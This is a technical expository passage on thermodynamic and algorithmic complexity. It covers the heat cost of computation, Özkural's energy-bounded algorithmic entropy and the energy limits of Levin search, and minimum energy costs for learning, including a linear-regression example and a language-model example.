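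Producing a given string with the least heat requires finding its shortest program. Kolchinsky and Wolpert prove that no computable method can turn every string into a program whose heat stays below a fixed limit. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, the device itself can't exist either. Anyone who had one could run a program that spells out y, measure the heat, and subtract it from the program's length to get K(y) up to a constant, which no program can do for every string.

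They also describe a "dominating" device, for which q(p) = K(p|y), the information about the program p that can't be recovered from its output y. A program that spells out y releases only a constant amount of heat on this device, because the whole program can be recovered from the output, so producing y with little heat doesn't require finding its shortest program. A program that contains a long random string and outputs nothing releases heat for the whole string. On any input, the dominating device releases at most a constant more heat than any given computable device, but the constant depends on the other device and can be very large.

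The dominating device isn't computable, but a sequence of computable devices can approximate it increasingly well. As with approximations to K, nobody can tell in general how close a particular one has come. On either ideal device, the minimum heat for producing a string hardly depends on the string, so it can't replace algorithmic entropy.

The model also leaves out running time. It treats a computation as one change from program to output within a fixed interval, and handles longer computations with a series of ever larger devices. If two programs have the same length and the same output, the coin-flipping device releases the same heat on both, even if one takes ten steps and the other 10^30. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish a machine that works step by step from a lookup table, and that it doesn't show how to build either. A more realistic machine,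 whose head can interact only with nearby memory cells, would generally release more heat at each step. A measure based on the energy programs actually use, such as Özkural's H_e, therefore needs information about the machine that these theorems don't provide.

### The entropy of a single state

Physicists usually calculate entropy from the probabilities of a system's states. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, develop a definition by Péter Gács that applies to one state at a time:

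S(x) = K(x) + log2 π(x)

Here x is a coarse-grained state, which groups together many microscopic arrangements, and π(x) is the volume of those arrangements in the space of all positions and momenta. If a few numbers such as temperature and pressure specify the state of a gas, K(x) is tiny and nearly all the entropy is in log2 π(x), which is Boltzmann's entropy. If the bit patterns in a computer memory all have the same volume, log2 π(x) is a constant that can be set to zero, and the entropy is K(x).

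This entropy limits how much work a system can do. If E(x) is the system's energy, its free energy is

F(x) = E(x) − K(x) · kT ln 2

In surroundings at a constant temperature, the work extracted can't exceed the drop in free energy, apart from small fluctuations. If every pattern of an n-bit memory has the same energy, a process that starts with pattern x and ends with a random one can extract at most about (n − K(x)) · kT ln 2 of work, where n − K(x) is roughly the number of bits by which x can be compressed. A gigabyte of zeros could supply 2.3 × 10^-11 joules in this way, and a gigabyte of random bits could supply none.

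Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the difference between algorithmic and Shannon entropy with a robot that tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Calculating from the probabilities gives half a charge of available work, which is the correct average over many robots, but each robot has either a full charge or none. The algorithmic entropy of the robot's actual state gives the correct amount in either case.

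They also argue that a useful entropy has to be incomputable. If a program could prove large lower bounds on some alternative entropy, a short program could find and print a high-entropy string, using the same kind of search as in the proof that K is incomputable. The short program could also reversibly clear an existing copy of the string by computing a second copy, using it to clear the first, and then running backward to remove the second. The total entropy would fall from a large value to almost nothing, violating the second law of thermodynamics. K avoids this problem because any string that a short program can find has a low K, however complex it looks.

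Like K, this entropy depends on the choice of universal machine. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even a 12-gigabyte interpreter would change it by less than 10^-12 joules per kelvin, which is negligible for an engine or a tank of gas. The change is not negligible for computer memory, because such an interpreter has about a hundred times as many bits as a billion-bit string. The argument therefore applies to data only if the machines have short interpreters. The theory also assumes that the evolution of a coarse-grained state depends only on that state and not on earlier ones. Which physical systems behave this way is still an open problem.

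Within this framework, a deterministic and reversible process f can change K(x) by at most about K(f) bits, however long it runs. A simple process can therefore produce very little entropy without a source of randomness.

Even the heat from erasing random bits need not be a permanent loss. Bennett showed that a memory can, in principle, cool its surroundings by absorbing random bits from them. Erasing the bits later returns the same amount of heat, so no net energy is lost over the whole cycle. Energy is lost for good when a machine discards order that it could have used. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a long string that looks random but comes from a deterministic computation. A machine can clear the string without releasing heat by running the computation backward, but a machine that doesn't use the string's origin has to treat it as random.

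### Erasing a billion pseudorandom bits

The pseudorandom generator described earlier, which turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits, shows how large the difference can be. If the generator's code is 2,000 bits long, the output's algorithmic entropy is at most 2,256 bits.

Someone who has the seed can clear the output in three stages:

1. Run the generator reversibly to produce a second copy of the billion bits.
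2. Use the second copy to clear the original.
3. Run the generator backward, which removes the second copy and everything else the run left behind.

Only the seed and the generator's code remain, and none of these stages has to release heat. Erasing the seed takes at least 256 · kT ln 2, or about 7 × 10^-19 joules. Erasing the code too raises the minimum to 6.5 × 10^-18 joules.

Someone who can't find the seed has to treat the string as a billion random bits. Erasing them takes at least 2.9 × 10^-12 joules, about four million times the minimum for erasing the seed.

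The saving requires a reversible machine. If the generator takes 10^12 steps and an ordinary computer erases one bit at each, a single run releases at least 2.9 × 10^-9 joules, a thousand times the heat of erasing the string directly. A reversible machine avoids this heat, but it must either store a history of 10^12 steps or use checkpoints and take many more steps.

Searching for the seed isn't worthwhile either. If testing each possible seed erased just one bit, the search would release about 3 × 10^56 joules of heat, far more energy than the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A reversible search could avoid the heat but would still take impossibly long.

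If the generator is secure, no efficient device without the seed can reliably clear such strings while releasing noticeably less heat, on average, than a billion bits' worth. A device that did so would still have to release at least that much on average for truly random strings, by Landauer's bound. Its heat would then distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which no efficient test can do for a secure generator. The string's algorithmic entropy is at most 2,256 bits whether or not the machine has the seed, so it can't determine which of the two amounts of heat the machine must release.

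## What is energy-bounded algorithmic entropy, and does it say anything new?

A complexity measure that accounts for energy therefore needs a separate energy term, just as Levin's Kt has a term for running time. Eray Özkural, who works on the theory of general-purpose AI, proposed several such measures in two 2015 papers. The last of them, energy-bounded algorithmic entropy, is Kt with energy in place of running time. How much it differs from Kt depends on what "energy" means.

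### The smallest machine that emits a message

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, starts from the fact that every stored bit takes up space. He defines the complexity of a message x as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it:

C_V(x) = min { V(M) : M emits x }

The machine could, for example, send out photons whose frequencies stand for the letters of the message. Two other measures replace the volume V(M) with the machine's energy or its action, which is energy multiplied by time. Other versions include the energy or action needed to build the machine. Özkural (2017) later proposed a measure of intelligence on the same physical basis in *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*.

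In Part I he aimed to avoid the arbitrary choice of a universal machine. A universal machine can give any chosen string an algorithmic entropy of 1 if the string is built into it. This trick fails under C_V because the built-in string adds to the machine's volume.

This is a real advantage, but someone still has to decide what counts as emitting a message and where the machine ends. Özkural concedes that the definition is too abstract to be useful until somebody connects it to physical law. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites his paper to support a more modest idea, that people who want to agree on one universal machine could pick one that is "accessible from physics".

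Özkural also points out a drawback of using elementary physics as the programming language, which is that it is the lowest-level one, so a description of anything on a human scale becomes extremely long. He proposes to fix this by giving the machine a memory bank of prior knowledge and measuring only what it needs in addition. The result then depends on the contents of the memory bank, much as K depends on the universal machine.

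If the volume must include all the memory a machine uses, then C_V is computable in principle, unlike K. A deterministic machine with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, so if it hasn't finished after 2^100 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will never finish. But 2^100 is about 10^30, so even a small volume allows an extremely long computation.

Özkural turns volume into a prior by giving each machine of volume V a weight proportional to e^(−λV). He suggests λ = 1 but adds that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. However, λ can't be much smaller than 1. If each unit of volume holds one bit, there are 2^V machines of volume V, and their combined weight is proportional to 2^V · e^(−λV), which grows with V when λ is below ln 2, about 0.69. The sum over all machines would still be finite, as Özkural says, because the observable universe is finite.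 But nearly all the weight would go to machines about as large as the universe, and the prior would no longer favor simple explanations.

### The energy of a search

In Part II, Özkural runs Levin search with a budget of energy instead of time. In phase i, each program of length l may use 2^(i − l) units of energy. Let π* be the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities, E(π*) the energy it uses, and H(μ) its length, which is Özkural's notation for K(μ). He calls the following quantity the conceptual jump energy:

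E(π*) · 2^H(μ)

He concludes that the search uses at least this much energy and at most twice as much. The upper limit should be corrected to a factor of up to four, like the one for time. The lower limit has a bigger problem, because a longer program that uses less energy may succeed first. If the shortest program has 20 bits and uses 10^30 units, its conceptual jump energy is about 10^36 units. But if a 30-bit program for the same source uses only 1,000 units, the search finds it after using at most 4.3 × 10^12 units.

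Part II calculates energy with a simple model in which a computation is a network of operations, memory cells and the links between them. Every operation, cell and link uses the same amount of energy and takes up the same space-time volume, which is space multiplied by the time it is occupied. For example, a Turing machine whose tape grows by one cell per step takes up t(t + 1)/2 units of space-time volume in t steps.

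Özkural's main theorem also includes the energy contained in the machine's own mass, by Einstein's formula E = mc². Up to a factor of 2, the total energy of the search is

(d_e · L(μ) + S(μ) · d_m · c²) · 2^H(μ)

Here L(μ) is the space-time volume π* takes up, and d_e is the energy used per unit of that volume. S(μ) is the space π* needs for memory, d_m is the density of the memory's material, and c is the speed of light. The first term is the conceptual jump energy again, because energy is proportional to space-time volume in this model.

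The second term is hard to justify. It multiplies the mass of the memory by 2^H(μ), as if every candidate program needed its own hardware. If one gram of memory is enough for a 100-bit program, the formula gives the energy in 1.3 × 10^27 kilograms of matter, about two-thirds of the mass of Jupiter. But a search that runs its programs one after another can reuse the same gram and doesn't consume it.

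### A ceiling of about 400 bits

Özkural derives the earlier limit of about 398 bits, for a search as large as the universe, from these bounds. Lloyd's 10^120 operations are 2^398.6, and the factor of 2 in the upper bound uses up one bit, which leaves 397.6. This ceiling holds only for a program that finishes in a single operation. A program that performs L operations lowers it to 397.6 − log2 L:

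| Operations the program performs | Ceiling on its length (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 398 |
| 1,000 | 388 |
| 10^12 | 358 |
| 10^30 | 298 |
| 10^60 | 198 |

Özkural acknowledges that the first row is unrealistic. He partly justifies it by saying that a personal computer or a brain has a volume of about one cubic meter, which makes that volume a natural unit. But his budget counts operations, and a computer of that size performs far more than one operation. If the unit is one cubic meter for one second, the budget must be counted in that unit too. Multiplying the present volume of the observable universe by its age gives roughly 10^98 such units, which lowers the ceiling to about 325 bits.

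The exact budget matters little, because a million times as many operations would raise the ceiling by only 20 bits. An energy budget can lower the ceiling by much more. The Sun will give off about 10^44 joules in its lifetime. If every step of the search erases one bit at room temperature, that is enough energy to guarantee finding programs that run for 1,000 steps only if they are no longer than a little over 200 bits.

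Özkural takes the existence of very simple universal computers as a sign that the universe may have existed long enough for its basic law to be discovered. The law may well be short enough, but testing it also takes time. A program that reproduced the universe's history operation by operation would perform 10^120 operations, using up the whole budget in one run. Testing the law on small experiments would take far fewer. The ceiling applies only to a search without prior information, and Özkural concludes from the ceiling that a learner has to build on what it already knows, as Solomonoff and Schmidhuber had argued.

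### What reversible computing changes

If each step erases one bit at room temperature, the earlier 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a conceptual jump energy of 3.6 × 10^12 joules. Özkural's upper limit is twice that, about 7 × 10^12 joules, which agrees with the earlier figure for the whole search.

Real computers need much more energy. At 10^-17 joules per step, Vitányi's figure for one bit operation, the search would take about 2.6 × 10^16 joules. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The search would take as much energy as they used in about five days.

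A reversible machine could avoid nearly all of this in principle. It would run each candidate program within its allowance, check the output, and run everything backward. It could then move on to the next program by counting, which is also reversible, so failed candidates would leave nothing to erase. At the end the machine would hold only the right program and the phase number, a little over 100 bits in total, and erasing those takes about 3 × 10^-19 joules. The factor of 2^100 therefore disappears from the minimum energy but remains in the number of steps.

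The machine also needs more memory to run backward. Li and Vitányi use a theorem that a reversible machine can simulate T steps in time proportional to T and memory proportional to S · T^ε, where S is the original memory and ε is any positive number. For 2^100 steps and ε = 0.1, the memory grows by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring a constant factor.

A reversible machine also needs something to drive it forward. Condon and colleagues explain that if it relies on random thermal motion, it wanders back and forth and takes about t² moves to complete t steps. Bennett suggested spending much less than kT ln 2 of energy on each step to push it forward. At 1% of kT ln 2 per step, the search would use about 7 × 10^10 joules, and its energy use would again be proportional to 2^100. Condon and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that argues the total energy needn't grow in proportion to t.

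### What counts as energy

Özkural defines the energy-bounded algorithmic entropy of a string as

H_e(x) = min { length(p) + log2 E(p) : U(p) = x }

where E(p) is the energy that the program p uses. This avoids the problem with the conceptual jump energy, because the minimum covers all programs that print x and not just the shortest. By the same argument as for Kt, a search that shares out energy finds x after using at most about 4 · 2^(H_e(x)) units.

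Özkural presents H_e as an extension of Levin's ideas and leaves further work on such measures for later. How it compares with Kt and K can be worked out from the definitions, and the answer changes with the meaning of E(p). The table gives an invented example in which three programs print the same string:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (bits) | 60 | 80 | 90 |
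| Steps | 10^18 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| Memory cells in use | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Score if each step uses one unit of energy | 120 | **100** | 110 |
| Score if each memory cell also uses one unit per step | 126 | 117 | **113** |
| Score if only unavoidable heat counts, with a minimum of one unit | **60** | 80 | 90 |

In the first case, every step uses the same energy e. Then E(p) is e times the running time, and

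H_e(x) = Kt(x) + log2 e

The same program minimizes both H_e and Kt, so H_e adds no information beyond Kt. When e is 10^-17 joules, H_e is always 56.5 bits lower than Kt. The natural energy prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^-length(p) / E(p), is the speed prior S_Kt multiplied by a constant. After normalization, it therefore makes the same predictions, with the same loss bound and the same doubly exponential computing time.

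*Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) still assumes that each step of a derivation dissipates at least kT ln 2, and uses this to derive a minimum energy for answering queries. Landauer's bound doesn't support this assumption for steps that erase nothing, so the result holds only for machines that erase at least one bit at every step.

H_e can differ from Kt if memory also needs power, as it does in Özkural's network model. A machine that starts using at most one new cell per step has at most about t cells after t steps, so it uses at most about t² units of energy. In these units, H_e is therefore at least Kt and exceeds it by at most about log2 t, where t is the running time of the program that determines Kt. In the example, t is a million, so the difference could be up to 20 bits, and it is 13. With memory powered, H_e includes the energy needed to keep a large memory running, which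 Kt leaves out. The loss bound for S_Kt also holds here, because a program that runs in polynomial time uses only a polynomial amount of energy.

The third case counts only physically unavoidable heat. A reversible machine can run any program without erasing anything, and on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's coin-flipping device the shortest program for any output releases a bounded amount of heat. If E(p) is always at least one unit, H_e(x) then equals K(x) up to a constant. This makes H_e incomputable again, because the proof that no program can compute K also applies to anything within a constant of K. Running longer no longer uses up a program's energy budget, so we can't rule out a slow program by waiting.

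The minimum of one unit is essential. Erasing a million bits at room temperature releases 2.9 × 10^-15 joules, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about −48, so without the minimum, a 40-bit program that erased a million bits would have a score of −8. If the energy can be as close to zero as the designer likes, the score has no lower limit, and H_e may not be defined.

The energy prior has the same problem. The weights 2^-length(p) of the programs that halt add up to at most 1, and dividing them by energies of at least 1 preserves this. Dividing by smaller numbers can push the sum above 1, and the 40-bit program alone would have a weight of more than 300. If all programs use at least some minimum energy, using that minimum as the unit of energy solves the problem. If there is no such minimum, the sum can be infinite, and then the weights can't be normalized into probabilities.

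In Part I, Özkural suggests a different energy prior for a source in thermal equilibrium. It gives a machine a weight proportional to e^(−E/kT), so every additional kT ln 2 of energy halves the weight. A million erasures then reduce the weight as much as a million extra program bits would. In H_e, with energy measured in units of one erasure, the same erasures add only 20 bits. The Part I prior would practically rule out any program that does much ordinary computing.

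Energy could also mean the energy that must be present in the machine, as in the Margolus-Levitin theorem. Özkural cites the theorem for a limit of about 3.3 × 10^33 operations per joule. But the theorem limits speed, so it sets no minimum for the total energy a program uses. It does set a minimum for action, proportional to the number of steps. On a machine that reached this limit, length plus the logarithm of action would again equal Kt plus a constant.

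### Does every learner have to pay this price?

Özkural's theorem is at best a lower bound on the energy required for Levin search. He describes it as a bound for optimal induction, but other learners don't have to try programs one by one.

For example, a source might produce random 1,000-bit strings, each with a label that is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. A typical subset takes about 1,000 bits to specify, so the conceptual jump energy is around 2^1000 units or more. But each labeled string gives a linear equation for the hidden subset, and slightly more than 1,000 of them almost always determine it. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds the subset in about 10^9 steps. At one erasure per step, the computation uses about 3 × 10^-12 joules.

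A learner using this method knows the form of the rule in advance but none of the 1,000 hidden bits. Levin search could also use the method if it searched for programs that learn from the data. One elimination program works for hidden subsets of any size n, so the search would take about n³ steps times an enormous constant. For large enough n, that total would be far below 2^n.

Quantum computers would reduce the exponent for a much wider class of searches. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* considers a speed prior for n-bit strings that includes only n-bit programs. The obvious way to compute it takes about n^4 · 2^n steps. A quantum algorithm that estimates how many programs print the string takes about n^4 · 2^(n/2). If the exponent were also halved in a search for a single program, the limit for a budget of 10^120 operations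 would rise from about 400 bits to nearly 800. Özkural's analysis covers only classical computers, though he notes that it could be extended to quantum ones.

Nobody has proved that every learner needs exponential time, even for models that are easy to check. As with K^t, deciding whether some program of at most l bits prints the data within a polynomial number of steps is in NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide this, and a learner could then find the shortest such program by determining its bits one at a time. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* describes what would then be possible, such as quickly finding the smallest circuit that outputs the human genome or a table of past stock prices.

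A proof that all learners need exponential time for such models would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. If every step uses the same energy, a proof that they need exponential energy would also prove P ≠ NP. Özkural's short derivation can't have established this.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) distinguishes two kinds of learner. If the learner has to state its hypothesis in a prescribed format, many learning problems are NP-complete. If it may use any fast algorithm as its hypothesis, the only known proofs that learning is hard rely on cryptographic assumptions, so even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that it is hard.

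The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has already shown that trying every possibility isn't always the best method. Computational Complexity reports a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux pointed out. If a Turing machine can guess a solution and check it in T steps altogether, an ordinary one can find out whether a solution exists in

2^(O(T · (log log T)³ / √(log T)))

steps. The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of T. For models that take time proportional to their length to guess and check, this eventually beats trying them all. Most models take much longer to check than to write down, and the formula then gives no improvement over trying them all. Like the new 3-SAT algorithms, it has no practical use in any case.

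An exponential lower bound does hold if a learner can only test candidates and a failed test reveals nothing about the others, which is how Levin search treats every problem. If the right program is equally likely to be any of 2^l candidates, a classical learner has to test about half of them on average.

### Where energy and time come apart

Dividing energy instead of time among programs is useful when a step of one program uses much more energy than a step of another. Suppose a 20-bit program and a 22-bit program solve the same problem in a billion steps each, and the longer one uses a thousandth of the energy per step. A search that divides time finds the 20-bit program first, while a search that divides energy finds the 22-bit program first and uses roughly 250 times less energy. This requires hardware that can measure each program's energy use and stop the program when its allowance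 runs out. On such hardware, the search uses no more energy than any other method, up to a constant factor, just as ordinary Levin search is optimal for time.

Other researchers have treated energy as a separate resource. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), Demaine, Lynch and colleagues count the information an algorithm destroys, separately from its time and memory. They built control logic, memory allocation and garbage collection that destroy no information and increase time and memory by only a constant factor. They also developed low-energy versions of standard algorithms for sorting and finding shortest paths. *Matrix Multiplication in Quadratic Time and Energy?* (2023) mentions another measure, the maximum number of gates in a circuit that output a 1, taken over all inputs. Either count could serve as E(p) in H_e, but some programs destroy no information, so the count of destroyed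 information would again need a minimum, such as a small amount added for every step.

Energy use also depends on the data and on what data the hardware's designer expected. Condon and colleagues study circuits in which each gate can be designed for its likely inputs. They measure the energy irreversibly lost beyond Landauer's minimum for the whole computation. A standard sorting circuit for n items has on the order of n log² n gates. If the items are random bits, the loss grows only in proportion to n, because most of the gates have an input that is easy to predict. If the items are distinct numbers in random order, the loss grows like n log² n. They conclude that this loss has no sensible worst-case value in general, so a definition of E(p) has to specify both the device and the inputs it was built for.

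Condon and colleagues' simplest example is a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1s. It can combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. It can also go through the bits one at a time, which uses the same number of gates (1,023) but takes about a hundred times as long. They prove that the first design loses energy in proportion to n, while the second design's loss stays below a constant.

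The slow design loses less energy because its running result is soon almost certain to be 0, and erasing a bit whose value is nearly certain takes very little energy. If each intermediate result has its own erasure gate, the fast design loses about 506 · kT ln 2 for 1,024 bits, and the slow one loses about 2.2 · kT ln 2.

Such differences change H_e only slightly, because it takes the logarithm of the energy. Clearing the 1,024 input bits releases another 1,024 · kT ln 2 in both designs, so their total heat differs by a factor of only about 1.5, which changes H_e by 0.6 bits. If only the unrecoverable loss counts, the difference is still just 8 bits. If a machine's most energy-intensive step uses a thousand times as much energy as its least energy-intensive one, H_e can exceed Kt by at most 10 bits when energy is measured in units of the smaller amount. A difference that small changes which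 program scores best only when the leading candidates already have similar scores.

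## How much energy must a learner spend for what it learns?

H_e concerns the energy a program uses to print a string. Learning, by contrast, produces a memory whose state depends on the source of the data. Mutual information measures this dependence as the average number of bits by which knowing the memory's state reduces uncertainty about the source. Physicists have derived minimum energies for acquiring such information, and their results don't assume that the learner searches through programs.

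### Remembering what doesn't help prediction

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a physical system driven by a random signal. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system. The system then relaxes and exchanges heat with its surroundings. Its state afterwards has some information about the current value of the signal, which they call memory, and some about the next value, which they call predictive power. When the signal changes again, the average work lost is

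lost work = kT ln 2 · (memory − predictive power)

with both quantities in bits.

The proof uses the system's free energy, which is its average energy minus kT ln 2 times the number of bits of uncertainty about its state, given the signal. The state stays the same while the signal changes, so the work done equals the rise in average energy. But the state is usually more uncertain given the new signal than given the old one, so the free energy rises by less than the work done. The difference is lost, and it equals kT ln 2 times the growth in uncertainty, which is exactly the memory minus the predictive power.

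For example, if a binary signal repeats its previous value 90% of the time and a system's state always matches the current value, the system has 1 bit of memory and 0.53 bits of predictive power. It therefore loses 0.47 · kT ln 2, or about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, at every step. If the signal were a series of coin tosses, the memory would have no predictive power and the loss would be kT ln 2. With the original signal, a system that matches the current value only 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of memory and 0.32 bits of predictive power. It loses less than half as much energy as the first system but predicts less well.

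Still and colleagues correctly conclude that any system with memory must be predictive to use energy as efficiently as possible. But their equation covers only the energy lost while the signal changes. It doesn't give a minimum energy for making predictions, because a system that stores nothing loses no energy this way. Relaxation can add to the total loss. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, show in simple models that useless memory accounts for all the dissipation only when the signal changes very slowly. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) proves a similar bound for devices that generate a pattern. Their excess work depends on the information about the pattern's past that they store and later discard, and that never shows up in its future.

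The result also assumes that the system can't influence the signal, which excludes a learner that chooses its own experiments. The system responds to the signal by a fixed rule, so it tracks the signal without adjusting any parameters.

### Learning by adjusting weights

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, let the parameters change. Their learner is a model neuron that has to answer +1 or −1 to each of a fixed set of input patterns. Its answers depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which start in thermal equilibrium. A spring-like force pulls each weight toward zero, thermal noise shakes it, and a learning force pushes it in a direction that depends on the correct answers. They proved that

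information about the correct answers ≤ rise in the weights' entropy + heat released

where everything is in bits, so the heat is divided by kT ln 2. The left side adds up, over all the patterns, the information that the neuron's answers have about the correct ones.

With one weight and one pattern, the learning force pushes the weight toward +ν or −ν, depending on the correct answer. If ν is 4 and the force starts suddenly, the weight releases 8kT of heat. If the force builds up over 100 times the weight's relaxation time, the weight releases only 0.16kT, and this heat approaches zero as the buildup gets slower.

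Learning one bit therefore need not release heat, but it raises the weight's entropy. The weight starts near zero and ends near +4 or −4, so someone who doesn't know the correct answer has almost one more bit of uncertainty about where it is. Returning the weight to its original state without access to the answer removes that bit, which releases at least about kT ln 2 of heat.

The correct answers in this model are random, so the neuron can only memorize them; there is no rule to discover. Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, consider a case closer to inductive inference. A "teacher" with hidden weights labels random inputs, and the neuron has to label inputs it hasn't seen. They prove that the neuron's information about a new input's label is at most the entropy rise of any single weight plus the heat that weight dissipates. A neuron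 that is wrong on 10% of new inputs has 0.53 bits of information about each label. If it has 1,000 weights, their entropy rises and heat must total at least about 530 bits, or 1.5 × 10^-18 joules.

This bound gets weaker over time. In a neuron with many weights, successive examples push each weight in conflicting directions, so the weights keep releasing heat after the error has stopped falling. Goldt and Seifert therefore derive a sharper bound that leaves out the heat needed to maintain this steady state. Three standard learning algorithms reach an efficiency of at most about 20% relative to the sharper bound. The share of total energy that goes into learning is smaller, because the heat left out grows without limit as the number of weights increases.

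### Bits learned per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use these results to define an efficiency of learning. Let Z stand for the unknown facts about the environment, such as the parameters of a source, and let W be the learner's internal state. The number of bits learned is

I(W after; Z | W before)

which is the information that the new state gives about Z to someone who already knows the old state. Dividing it by the energy used gives the bits learned per joule. They call the numerator epiplexity, although Finzi and colleagues use that name for the length of a program.

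The limit on a learner's efficiency assumes a general form of Goldt and Seifert's inequality. A learner's state can't contain more information about the source Z than about the data that came from Z, so the inequality also limits the information about Z. In a closed cycle, the memory has the same entropy at the end of each round of learning as at the start, so the limit depends only on the heat released. Each bit learned then releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which limits a learner at room temperature to about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. Learning a source with 1,000 unknown bits would require at least 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, whereas a Levin search for it could take more than 2^1000 steps.

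Takahashi and Hayashi also show how a learner given blank memory can exceed the ceiling. Suppose Z is a string of n bits and the learner has a register of n zeros. The learner flips its own bit wherever Z has a 1, so if Z is 1011, the register changes from 0000 to 1011. The register now holds a perfect copy of Z, and the learner has learned n bits if Z is random. Repeating the flips would restore the zeros, so the operation is reversible and can release as little heat as we like if it runs slowly enough. The number of bits learned per joule therefore has no upper limit.

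This doesn't violate any law of physics, because the blank register is a resource. Like the gigabyte of zeros described earlier, a register of n zeros could supply n · kT ln 2 of work before the copying but not after. If the register previously held random bits, clearing it released at least that much heat. Counting energy only from the blank register onward omits this heat, and including it restores the limit of one bit per kT ln 2. The heat comes from preparing memory for reuse rather than from the copying, and it can be avoided while the original string is still available to clear the copy.

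The definition has a problem that including the memory doesn't solve. Suppose the register starts with n random bits instead of zeros, and the learner performs the same flips. The register is as random afterwards as before and the process need not release heat, so this is a closed cycle. Comparing the old contents with the new ones would reveal Z, so the formula counts n bits as learned. But the learner has overwritten the old contents, and the new ones alone contain no information about Z. The ceiling therefore doesn't hold for the formula as written, though it does hold for the information that the final state alone contains about Z, if the learner knew nothing about Z beforehand.

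### A language-model example

Takahashi and Hayashi apply a practical substitute to two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On a standard word-prediction test, the smaller model uses 3.44 bits to encode a token and the larger one uses 2.98, so over a billion tokens the larger model would use about 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits.

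The estimated training energy is 2.9 × 10^9 joules for the smaller model and 7.3 × 10^9 joules for the larger, based on the number of arithmetic operations and assuming 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule. Dividing the bits the larger model saves by the extra energy it uses gives about 0.1 bits per joule.

The result depends on the choice of a billion tokens. With a trillion tokens it would be 100 bits per joule, although neither model would have learned anything more. At 3.5 × 10^30 tokens it would pass the supposed ceiling. The figure therefore measures how much the larger model saves in use, so it can't be compared with a limit on stored information.

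A fairer comparison uses the size of the model. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the larger model can't store more than 1.6 × 10^10 bits of information. It therefore learned at most 2.2 bits per joule, about 10^20 times less than the ceiling.

### The cost of fitting a line

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculate a minimum for one of the simplest learning tasks. The data are n pairs of numbers, x and y, where y is x times an unknown slope plus random noise. Both x and the noise follow the normal distribution. A computer loads the pairs into blank registers, calculates the slope that fits best, and erases everything except the slope. By Landauer's bound, the minimum average heat is

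kT ln 2 · (n · entropy of one pair − entropy of the slope)

To find these entropies, they analyze how computers store numbers. A single-precision number takes up 32 bits, but some of these are predictable. If the number comes from a normal distribution centered on zero, its entropy is about 26.5 bits, whatever the spread. The entropy of an (x, y) pair is slightly less than twice that because x and y are related. If the slope contributes as much to the variation in y as the noise does, it is 52.4 bits.

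The heat therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of data points, while the benefit of more data shrinks. The table assumes that x and the noise have a standard deviation of 1 and that the true slope, drawn from the same distribution, happens to be 1. The information about the slope comes from a separate calculation that uses the standard formula for normal distributions.

| Data points | Mean squared error above the minimum | Information about the slope (bits) | Minimum heat (joules) |
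|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^-18 |
| 102 | 1% | 3.3 | 1.5 × 10^-17 |
| 1,002 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 1.5 × 10^-16 |

With 1,002 points, the computer erases about 52,500 bits to learn 5 bits, so it learns about 10,000 times fewer bits per joule than the closed-cycle ceiling allows. D'Ambrosia and colleagues attribute roughly 90% of the heat to the precision of the stored numbers. Most of the stored digits record noise. Storing measurements with 8 significant bits instead of 24 would reduce the entropy of a pair to about 20 bits and hardly affect the fit.

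They also calculate the minimum heat for stochastic gradient descent, which starts with a guess and corrects it after each small batch of data. This minimum again grows in proportion to the number of data points used. If more accurate predictions earn more money but energy has a price, more data eventually isn't worth buying.

These figures are minimums for a computer that discards its data irreversibly. D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that reversible methods for linear regression exist, which could keep the slope and clear the data without releasing heat, as long as the original measurements were still available. The calculation therefore gives the minimum energy needed to discard the data irreversibly, which is usually the practical choice but isn't required to learn the slope.

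Using the fitted line takes almost no energy in this model, because multiplication by a known slope can be undone, apart from rounding. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, finds a similar difference between learning and use in a much larger class of models. He represents a neural network as a system of springs that are all relaxed when every layer has the values the network should compute. When the input changes slowly, the system moves from one relaxed state to another, and the work required approaches zero as the change gets slower.

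At the fastest usable speed, the minimum energy per answer is about kT for each unit in the widest layer. A network 10,000 units wide would need about 4 × 10^-17 joules per answer, however many parameters it has. Writing each parameter during training takes a few kT, even at the slowest speed. Tkachenko concludes that a neural network's unavoidable energy use comes from its memory rather than its arithmetic.

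### What prior knowledge can save

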